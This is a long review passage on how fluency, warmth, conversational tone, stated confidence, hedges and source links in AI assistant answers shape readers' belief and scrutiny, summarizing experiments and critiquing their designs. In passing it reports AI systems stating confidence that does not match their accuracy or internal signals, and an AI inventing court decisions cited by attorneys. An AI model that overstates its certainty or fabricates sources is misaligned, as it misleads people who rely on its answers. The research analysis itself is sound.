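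In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. They judged the easier-to-read statements true somewhat more often. Readers can also take easy prose as a sign that the writer is competent. In 2006 the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer found that writers who used needlessly long words seemed less intelligent to their readers.

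The "truth effect" is a rise in belief that comes from familiarity or ease. *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth* (Vidotto, 2026) lists it among the reasons that readers can feel a language model has set out to deceive them. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites work by Mayerhofer and colleagues (2025) in which several people said a chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense." The wrong answer about the rice would also sound reasonable, because the sentence about reheating is short, matches what most people know about germs, and contains nothing that would make them stop and reread.

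A feeling of ease could lower scrutiny as well as raise belief. Chaiken's model would suggest that a smooth answer might make people feel sure enough to stop thinking sooner. But clear writing helps people who want to weigh the reasons, because a weak reason is easier to spot in a plain sentence than in a tangled one. Fluent prose could therefore either narrow or widen the gap between how much people agree with strong reasons and how much they agree with weak ones, and the theories do not settle which.

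The effect on belief may also depend on contrast. In 2008 Jochim Hansen, Alice Dechêne and Michaela Wänke found that easy-to-read statements seemed truer mainly when they followed statements that were harder to read. If so, the effect might fade for someone who reads an assistant's polished prose all day.

If people are less careful when text is easy to read, making it harder to read might make them more careful. Adam Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues made this idea famous in 2007 with a study that gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the puzzles in a small gray font solved more of them than the other students did.

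The finding did not hold up. In 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many puzzles people solved. They also found no benefit at particular levels of cognitive ability or in particular experimental settings. Their result suggests that clumsier answers from an assistant would not make people think harder, and they might make its reasons more difficult to judge. The result doesn't count against the separate finding that ease raises belief.

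### Polished text from ChatGPT

Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, compared ChatGPT's prose with Wikipedia's. Their 606 participants each read four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Two were the openings of Wikipedia articles, and ChatGPT wrote the other two when asked for a dictionary article of about the same length. Each participant saw all four texts in the same layout, which was either plain text or an imitation of ChatGPT's interface or a Wikipedia page. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how well 11 descriptions, such as "accurate" and "honest," fitted each text.

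The layout made no detectable difference. The median rating for trustworthiness was 4.25 in all three layouts, and reading times were about the same. Participants rated ChatGPT's texts slightly clearer than Wikipedia's (median 4.50 against 4.33) and read them about 5% faster per word, while doing equally well on the comprehension questions. But they did not rate ChatGPT's texts as more competent or more trustworthy.

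This counts somewhat against the idea that readers trust a text more when it is easy to read, but it wasn't a strong test. Wikipedia's introductions are already well edited, and ratings above 4 on a five-point scale have little room to rise. Ratings of clarity and competence did correlate (r = 0.64). That could be because clear writing made a text seem competent, or because some people gave generous ratings for everything.

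Faster reading is not evidence of less scrutiny here either. Huschens and colleagues had checked ChatGPT's texts and found no major mistakes, so a careless reader had little to miss. The study found no increase in belief and no clear drop in scrutiny.

The layout result is also narrow, because every layout held the same encyclopedia-style text. The experiment tested the look of a chatbot, not a conversational way of writing. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues in which a conversational presentation made information seem more credible than static text did, and made people worse at detecting inaccuracies. Those people may have looked less carefully, or given the benefit of the doubt to more of what they read.

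Even people whose task is to find errors may judge answers by how well they are written. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge answers from several language models over three rounds. The evaluators often conflated qualities that the researchers wanted to keep separate, such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible.

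This looks more like a fall in scrutiny than anything in the comparison with Wikipedia. But Oliveira and colleagues changed both the tasks and the rating method between rounds, so they could not isolate the effect of polished wording. Dense tasks make content harder to judge, however well the answers are written. The evaluators may have stopped checking because it had become too much work, and only then turned to fluency.

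### Conversational answers and the machine heuristic

The machine heuristic, a stereotype about machines that people apply as a shortcut, also affects how they receive an assistant's advice. In its positive form, people assume that machines are accurate and objective, so a person might accept an assistant's tax calculation without checking it. In its negative form, they assume that machines lack intuition and human judgment, so the same person might dismiss the assistant's advice about a family quarrel without considering the reasons. Both forms are rules of thumb about the adviser, like "experts know best."

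*Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, reports an experiment on whether a conversational style makes people trust false information. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan in advance. McVerry (2026) described it for Penn State University in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a sample question and received false information in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

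People who received the more conversational answers were more likely to find the information credible and applied the negative machine heuristic less. Sundar attributes this to conversational answers seeming tailored to the person's question, which people do not expect from a machine.

This is evidence that people believed more false advice, not that they scrutinized it less. Someone who dismisses the ginger claim because a computer can't understand illness has used a rule of thumb that happened to protect them, without examining the claim. If a conversational style makes people rely less on that rule, more of them will believe the claim even if they all think about it as much as before. The same change would help when the advice is right, because fewer people would reject it for coming from a machine. Every answer in the experiment was false, so it could not measure how well people tell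 true advice from false.

Liao and Sundar also varied what people could do to verify the answer:

| Condition | What the person saw |
|---|---|
| Warning only | A small icon warning that the information might be incorrect |
| Required check | A verification button that they had to click to proceed |
| Optional check | A verification button that they could click if they wished |
| No check | No means of verification |

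The verification system let people see whether evidence backed the answer, and nearly half of those who had the option used it. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button; the warning icon alone did not lower it. People who verified the information were also less likely to believe the false claims.

With the optional button, this pattern could appear even if checking had no effect on trust. Suppose half the participants are doubtful from the start and would rate the chatbot's credibility at 3 out of 7, and the other half would rate it at 5. If only the doubtful half clicks, people who clicked will show less trust than people who did not. The required button is a better test of the effect of checking because trusting people have to click it too.

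Even when checking lowers trust, it may not make people think harder about the advice. Someone who learns that no evidence supports the ginger claim can reject it on that basis alone. Choosing to click the button was itself a form of scrutiny, but the same people might not examine the next answer any more closely if it came without one.

If a conversational style lowers scrutiny, it should also make people less likely to check answers when checking is optional. Testing this requires comparing how often people check answers in each style, and Yazan and colleagues did this for warmth.

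### Warmth and the decision to check

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions of fact, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed an answer to each question, and three of the six were wrong. Participants could send the chatbot messages, click a web search button or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened. They earned a small reward for accuracy.

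About half the participants used a neutral chatbot and the rest used a warm one. The warm chatbot's first answers had the same content as the neutral ones but added emojis and emotional words. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

The effects of warmth are shown below as odds ratios with 95% intervals, calculated from the study's estimates. A ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high with the warm chatbot, and a ratio of 1 means warmth made no difference.

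| What participants did | Odds ratio, warm against neutral | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.92 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was correct | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.84 |
| Chose the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.35 |
| Sent the chatbot a message | 0.49 | 0.09 to 2.52 |
| Opened another AI source | 1.27 | 0.28 to 5.75 |
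| Opened any other website | 0.55 | 0.10 to 3.11 |

If a person would agree with a neutral chatbot's wrong answers 35% of the time, the first ratio means a rise to about 52%.

Yazan and colleagues emphasize the effect on wrong answers because only that effect was statistically significant (p = .030, against .057 for correct answers). But the two effects are almost the same size. Warmth seems to have made people more willing to agree in general, but there is no sign that it made them worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy across all six questions did not reliably change. Each question had three wrong options, so some of the people who followed the warm chatbot into an error might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

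The last three rows of the table concern checking, and none shows a reliable effect. The study therefore found more belief but no evidence of less scrutiny. It does not rule out less scrutiny, because the interval for opening other websites runs from a tenfold drop in the odds to a threefold rise.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never opened one. People were about equally likely to open such a site whether the chatbot was right or wrong (p = .922), so its errors did not seem to prompt checking. They were more likely to open one when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

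People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look at other websites. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an existing attitude that shapes checking, but participants filled in the trust scale after the quiz, in which the chatbot had been wrong half the time. Someone who checked every answer could have found several errors and trusted the chatbot less.

When the chatbot was wrong, participants who visited more of the other websites were not reliably more accurate (p = .585). The choice of questions may partly explain this. One question asked when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. The study counted 2009, for France, as the correct answer, and the chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, when Estonia established a legal basis for internet access. Sources disagree on this, so a careful person could read several and still side with the chatbot.

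People who tended to consult additional AI tools were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues recommend doing so as a way of checking. But in their analysis, people were no more accurate on questions where they opened more AI sources than usual (p = .978), so the higher accuracy may reflect who uses several tools rather than a benefit of using them.

People who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they were not reliably more likely to check its answers. They may have been better at judging what they read, which a log of web pages would not show.

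The setting probably made checking more common than it would be at home. Every question came with a search button, and participants knew that the extension was recording the pages they opened. Most people who started the survey left after the introduction, which asked them to install the extension. The neutral chatbot was also rated fairly warm, averaging 4.78 out of 7 against 5.66 for the warm version. A curt chatbot might have produced a larger difference.

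### When friendliness does not raise belief

Other studies have found mixed results on whether a pleasant manner makes people more credulous. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and varied how polite an AI chatbot was. Politeness made people less susceptible to the chatbot's false answers, the opposite of what the results on warmth would suggest.

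One possible explanation is that people pay closer attention to a pleasant assistant, as they seemed to do with the attractive source in Puckett and colleagues' 1983 experiment. But people might have accepted fewer correct answers from the polite chatbot too. Politeness also differs from warmth, since an assistant can be courteous without emojis or enthusiasm. Enthusiasm can put people off. Only seven of Yazan and colleagues' participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

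*Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) examined conversations in which US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. It measured how credible people found the responses, not how closely they scrutinized them. People rated more positive responses as more credible, but differences between users mattered more. Younger people and those who accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate change closely or already knew ChatGPT tended to give higher ratings. The link with positive tone is only a correlation. ChatGPT may write more positively when it confirms a claim than when it rejects one, and people may find a confirmation easier to believe.

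Yazan and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments with different results. Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse. Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that a chatbot's warmth made using it seem less risky but did not make people more accepting of it.

The finding about risk suggests a way warmth could reduce scrutiny without making an assistant seem more competent. If a friendly tone makes a question about medicine or savings feel less serious, people may settle for less certainty and stop thinking sooner, as in Chaiken's model. Whether the assistant's reasons are strong or weak should then matter less to them, and this effect should shrink when something reminds them of the consequences of a mistake.

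## Does a confident tone lower scrutiny, and does expressed uncertainty restore it?

An AI assistant can state a guess in the same tone as an established fact. People tend to believe confident human advisers, but those advisers sometimes hesitate. Experiments with AI answers show that readers believe confident answers more and accept hedged ones less. There is much weaker evidence that a confident tone makes readers think less about an answer, or that hedging makes them think more.

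### Why assistants sound sure

After training a language model to predict text, companies usually train it to produce answers that people prefer. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question and choose the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like it. Someone comparing two answers about a drug interaction may not know which is correct, but can easily tell which sounds more confident. If people choose the more confident answer, training rewards a confident tone whether or not the answer is correct.

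*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the preferences in such training data were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) suggests that because people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, training on their preferences may produce explanations that are more convincing than they should be. Another possible cause, unrelated to preferences, is that a model writes each word to fit the words before it, so once it has given an answer, it may go on to produce an explanation that supports it. Steyvers and colleagues did not test either idea.

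*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2025 work by Ulmer and colleagues in which models hedged little because they favored helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. It also cites a finding by Jackson and colleagues that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A frightened patient might therefore hear less about uncertainty than a calm one.

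A model that sounds sure may still hold information about its chance of being wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of how likely an answer is to be right. The confidence the models stated followed a separate, almost unrelated internal pattern. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal cut calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

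### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

How well stated confidence matches accuracy varies widely between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They graded these probabilities using the Brier score, on which lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105), while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

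Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%. This does not prove that all five were badly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. The stock adviser who always said 70%, for example, was perfectly calibrated but scored 0.21. But Flash-Lite scored worse than 0.25, which no perfectly calibrated model can do, so its confidence was clearly misleading.

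Weak models can be far more overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that got 16% to 29% of ten-choice questions right. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

Stronger models can be close on average. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a short quiz on reading charts:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
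|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Grok-4.6 (xAI) | 88.7% | 94.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 97.8% | 84.3% |

Only Gemini was much too confident. But even a well-calibrated model's confidence may not help readers find its errors. A model that is right 97% of the time and states 98% confidence in every answer is almost perfectly calibrated, yet readers can't use that number to tell which 3% of the answers are wrong.

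Sánchez also asked models questions about a folder of invented financial documents. The six models in this test answered 83% to 89% of the questions correctly when the folder held only the relevant documents, and 68% to 81% when it also held irrelevant ones. According to Sánchez, a model doing this work states the same confidence whether it is right or wrong.

All these figures come from asking a model for its confidence as a percentage. People rarely ask for one, and a model that would give 60% if asked may still answer without hedging.

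### What readers conclude from tone and length

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well readers can judge an answer from its wording. Their 301 participants in the United States each saw 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, some to multiple-choice exam questions and others to trivia questions. The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer but did not show it to participants. Participants read the answer and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

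Of these participants, 122 read the models' default explanations and generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. The choice of questions may have contributed. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the whole set right. People used to better results on everyday questions would have overestimated the accuracy of these answers for that reason alone.

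The model's own probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers' estimates did, and the choice of questions explains this second gap less easily. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do reliably better.

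The other 179 participants read altered answers, worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' estimates closely followed the wording. They also rose with length, from bare answers (a median of 9 words) to short explanations (24 to 34 words) to long ones (64 to 115 words).

Longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same measure, where guessing gives 50%, readers scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. The extra text therefore seems to have increased belief in right and wrong answers alike.

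Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations at a shallow level and relied on cues such as length. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) goes further and says that length and fluency trigger a rule of thumb that bypasses real checking. The experiment does not establish either claim, because it included neither an argument-quality test nor a record of readers' thoughts. Most participants also knew too little to judge the answers. When they rejected the model's choice on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Somebody could therefore read 115 words about colliding carts closely, find nothing they could fault, and feel surer as a result.

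Steyvers and colleagues used the same data to examine what could happen if an assistant's wording followed its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings in which wording and confidence happened to match, so "not sure" went with a low probability and "sure" with a high one. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the default explanations. Readers could have done this just by following the words "I am not sure," so the improvement is not evidence that they read more closely.

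Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could now recognize a doubtful answer but had nothing better to replace it with. The same warning would be more useful to someone who could leave the question open or ask a doctor.

### When a hedge helps

A hedge can make people less willing to accept answers in general, help them tell right answers from wrong ones, or lead them to check elsewhere.

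Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and hedges on 20. A reader accepts every unhedged answer and half of the hedged ones, without considering the reasons. A decision is correct if the reader accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| Where the hedges fall | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
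| No hedges | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| At random (16 on right answers, 4 on wrong) | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Mainly on wrong answers (4 on right, 16 on wrong) | 78 | 12 | 86 |

The reader accepts 90 answers in both of the lower rows, so counting acceptances alone would not distinguish harmful hedges from helpful ones. On average, each hedge changes this reader's number of correct decisions by 0.5, down if the answer is right and up if it is wrong. The hedges therefore help only if more than half of them fall on wrong answers. That threshold is lower when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. If it is four times as bad, the harms and benefits of even the random hedges balance.

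If the reader looks up every hedged answer and always finds the truth, they will catch 4 errors in 20 searches when the hedges are random and 16 when they are well placed. The only harm from random hedges would then be the time spent searching, but a reader who kept finding that the hedged answers were right would probably stop looking them up.

### "I'm not sure, but"

The exact phrase used to express confidence strongly affects how often people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on answers introduced with "I am certain it's" 96% of the time, compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", and only 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

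Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on fuller answers. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them check any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four of them right and four wrong. For two groups, half the answers, chosen at random, opened with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like," and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like."

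| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers shown | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy, compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects. People who saw no AI answers were the most accurate, but half of the AI's answers were wrong.

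The gain in accuracy came mostly from people following fewer wrong answers. In the first-person group, people accepted 92.2% of right answers when they were plain and 89.2% when they were hedged. They accepted 56.4% of plain wrong answers and 48.0% of hedged ones. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, of 1.26 for plain answers and 1.29 for hedged ones. The hedge therefore made people slightly less accepting but hardly any more discerning. With impersonal hedges, d′ fell from 1.18 to 0.91.

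A randomly placed hedge does not indicate which answers are wrong, so it could help people tell right answers from wrong ones only by making them think harder about the hedged answer or check it. These figures show no sign that it did. But people in the first-person group seemed to tell right from wrong better, even on answers without a hedge, than people who never saw a hedge (d′ = 0.76). Seeing an assistant admit doubt about some questions may have made people more careful with all of them, though this is tentative because the estimates come from separate exploratory analyses.

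The AI's low accuracy also made random hedges look better than they would in normal use. When half of all answers are wrong, about half of the randomly hedged ones are wrong too, and a general drop in acceptance does little harm. If an assistant is right nine times out of ten, most random hedges would fall on correct answers.

The evidence on whether hedging makes people check answers more is mixed. In the first-person group, people said they had done their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones. But the software recorded no reliable difference in how often they clicked the links in the AI's answers (9.9% for hedged and 14.3% for plain). People took longer over hedged answers, but the difference was reliable only for impersonal hedges (2.23 minutes, against 1.84 for plain answers). One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct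 most of the time."

First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system, with an average rating of 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges. Companies may therefore have a commercial reason to avoid the wording that worked best.

### What later work adds

A pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found a much larger effect on checking. People clicked a "View Source" button for 70% of answers with a hedge and 30% of answers without one. But the study had only six participants, and the button was their only way to check an answer, which probably made them more likely to use it.

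An assistant's confidence may also affect how sure people feel about their own judgment. Koch describes a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's self-confidence followed the confidence an AI system expressed. After working with a highly confident system, people stayed more confident even once it was gone. Feedback on their answers reduced this effect but did not remove it. Confidence picked up this way could bring people to Chaiken's sufficiency threshold sooner and so reduce scrutiny, but the experiment, as Koch describes it, measured confidence and not how much people thought.

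### Marking words, reasons or whole answers

A single hedge at the start of an answer does not show which part is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether marking uncertainty more precisely would help. They gave eight medical questions, adapted from the same collection that Kim and colleagues used, to 192 people in the United States, most of whom had university degrees. Participants saw answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong, and could click links or use a built-in Google search.

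A quarter of the participants saw no marks of uncertainty. Another quarter saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, shown as a bar. The third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw individual words shaded red, with darker red for words the model had given a lower probability.

| Uncertainty marks | Agreed with the AI overall | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
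|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 |
| Claims and arguments | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 |

Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so it seems to have increased acceptance in general. Readers may have mistakenly treated the unshaded words as if someone had approved them. A word's probability depends partly on how many other words would have fitted. A model can give "often" a lower probability only because "usually" would fit too, and it can give a high probability to every word of a false sentence.

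A score for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not reliably change whether they agreed with the AI or checked its answer. This falls short of what a designer would want, because lower confidence is useful only if it leads people to make a better decision or take another look.

The diagram reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it ran a web search for 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% among those who saw no marks. They also clicked links less often (31.8% compared with 55.7%). Another analysis in the paper gives much lower click rates for the diagram group, so it is more certain that clicking fell than how much it fell. Participants who saw the diagram were also more likely to say they had based their answer on the AI.

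People who saw the diagram did less outside checking, but they may have scrutinized the answers just as closely. The diagram showed arguments for and against the main claim, so they may have weighed those instead of opening websites. They took about as long per question as the other groups. They also searched more than twice as often when the AI was wrong (33.9%) as when it was right (15.7%), whereas people who saw no marks showed no reliable difference, so the diagram may have directed searches to the answers that needed them. However, people who saw the diagram accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no marks, so any closer examination of the arguments did not help them reject those answers.

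The experiment cannot show that the level of detail alone caused these differences, because each version used a different display and the word shading came from the model's probabilities, while the other scores came from asking the model how uncertain it was. Villavicencio and colleagues did not correct the scores for overconfidence because they wanted to test the kind of signal current systems might show. Better-calibrated scores might have led to different behavior.

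None of the marks reliably improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups. The questions were hard enough that checking often failed. One participant said they had carefully checked their answers by web search and felt very confident in them, but they got only half right, no better than guessing.

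## Do labels, credentials and mentions of sources stand in for evidence?

An assistant can make an answer look well supported by writing "research shows" or "experts agree." It can also link to the research, so readers can check whether it supports the answer. In the rice example, the assistant might write that food safety experts recommend reheating rice thoroughly, which gives the reader no source to check. A link to a food agency's page would let the reader learn about the heat-resistant toxin.

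A mention of unnamed experts is only an authority cue. A link can also lead readers to evidence if they open it and compare the source with the answer, but readers who don't open it may still trust the answer more because it looks sourced.

Named sources can also be made up. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) uses the example of *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned attorneys for submitting court decisions that an AI system had invented. The attorneys could have discovered this by looking up the decisions.

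### Claims of support in real conversations

Biswas and Lin studied how often assistants mention authorities and how often they provide links. They analyzed 489,283 pairs, each containing an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people had agreed to contribute. In 368,644 of the pairs, the answer contained something checkable and the user's reply engaged with it.

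Of these qualifying answers, 31.9% attributed something to research, reports, experts or another outside authority, about 24 times the 1.33% that contained a web address. The two were almost uncorrelated, so answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address.

The figure for attribution is probably too high. Software searched for set patterns of words, and when a reviewer checked about 20 of the answers it flagged, only 67% contained an attribution. If that rate held for all the flagged answers, about 21% of answers would contain an attribution that the software caught, or 16 for every web address. Nobody measured how many attributions the software missed.

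The figure for web addresses probably understates what people saw. The ChatGPT and Gemini records do not preserve separate lists of sources that may have appeared on the screen. Perplexity, a search service, normally shows its sources, but only 0.5% of its answers had an address in the text. Its records keep some sources separately, yet about 40% of its answers that seemed to cite something had no source preserved.

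A language model sorted the users' replies, counting a reply such as "What is your source?" as checking and one that disputed or corrected the answer as challenging. Checking and challenging replies together made up 28.7% of qualifying replies, and the rest went along with the answer. A reviewer who did not see the model's labels agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels.

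Users questioned answers that mentioned authority slightly more often than other answers, the opposite of what we would expect if such mentions made people less careful. After an answer with an attribution, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 18% higher, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 7% higher. This does not show that attributions make people careful, because assistants may mention research mainly on disputed subjects, which people would question anyway. Users also questioned answers with links more often, perhaps because some had already asked for evidence and kept pressing after they got it.

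Expressed uncertainty was the only feature that reliably shifted users toward checking an answer rather than challenging it, and the difference was small. It raised the ratio of checks to acceptances by 10% and the ratio of challenges to acceptances by 4%. For example, if 10 users check an unhedged answer for every 100 who accept it, about 11 would check a hedged answer for every 100 who accept it. The difference was clearer in conversations about technical problems, where hedged answers received somewhat more checks and fewer challenges.

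The wording of an answer only weakly predicted what the user would do next. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the answer's features scored 0.55. Predictions based on the conversation's opening topic, its purpose and how far it had gone scored 0.59.

Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users questioned the assistant in about 70% or more of their replies. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than help with writing (5.2%).

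Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one, but most of this link disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation. It seems that some people question answers often, or that people question answers more on some subjects, and that questioning one answer does little to prompt them to question the next. This fits the experiment on warm chatbots, where checking also depended mainly on the person.

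The transcripts also miss a great deal of checking because they do not record clicks or web searches. Someone who looks up an answer, finds it is right and keeps chatting counts as accepting it, while someone who finds an error and leaves is not counted at all. The 28.7% is therefore the share of replies with visible questioning, and actual scrutiny could be much higher.

### When source links help people catch errors

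Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of links in an experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere.

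The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last column gives d′ (discrimination), calculated from these rates.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

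The negative values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible.

When there was no explanation, adding links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. A general boost in trust would have raised both rates. People also took longer when they had links, and the increase was larger for wrong answers (from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes) than for right ones (from 1.05 to 1.24). Some probably noticed that the answer conflicted with its sources and tried to resolve the conflict. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer because the sources contradicted it.

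However, most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one for all four answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time and followed the wrong answer the other 63%. People gave the correct answer 24.2% of the time when they had links but left them closed, and 19.5% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so part of the difference may come from who they were.

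When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links helped some people find the error, but 68% still answered incorrectly. The links also raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested links under favorable conditions. They found that the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so anyone who read them had a good chance of noticing that they contradicted the answer. A link to a page that repeats the assistant's mistake would not help in the same way.

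Some errors were visible in the answer itself. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil said that the country had more than two-thirds of the continent's people, then gave figures of 213 million out of about 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves like this, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. This suggests that some people were weighing the content. However, the contradictions were unplanned and occurred in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways.

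### Trust in sources that people have not opened

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a study in which 4,927 people, chosen to represent US adults, read answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. Reference links made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them. The increase was the same whether the links were valid or were broken, irrelevant or invented.

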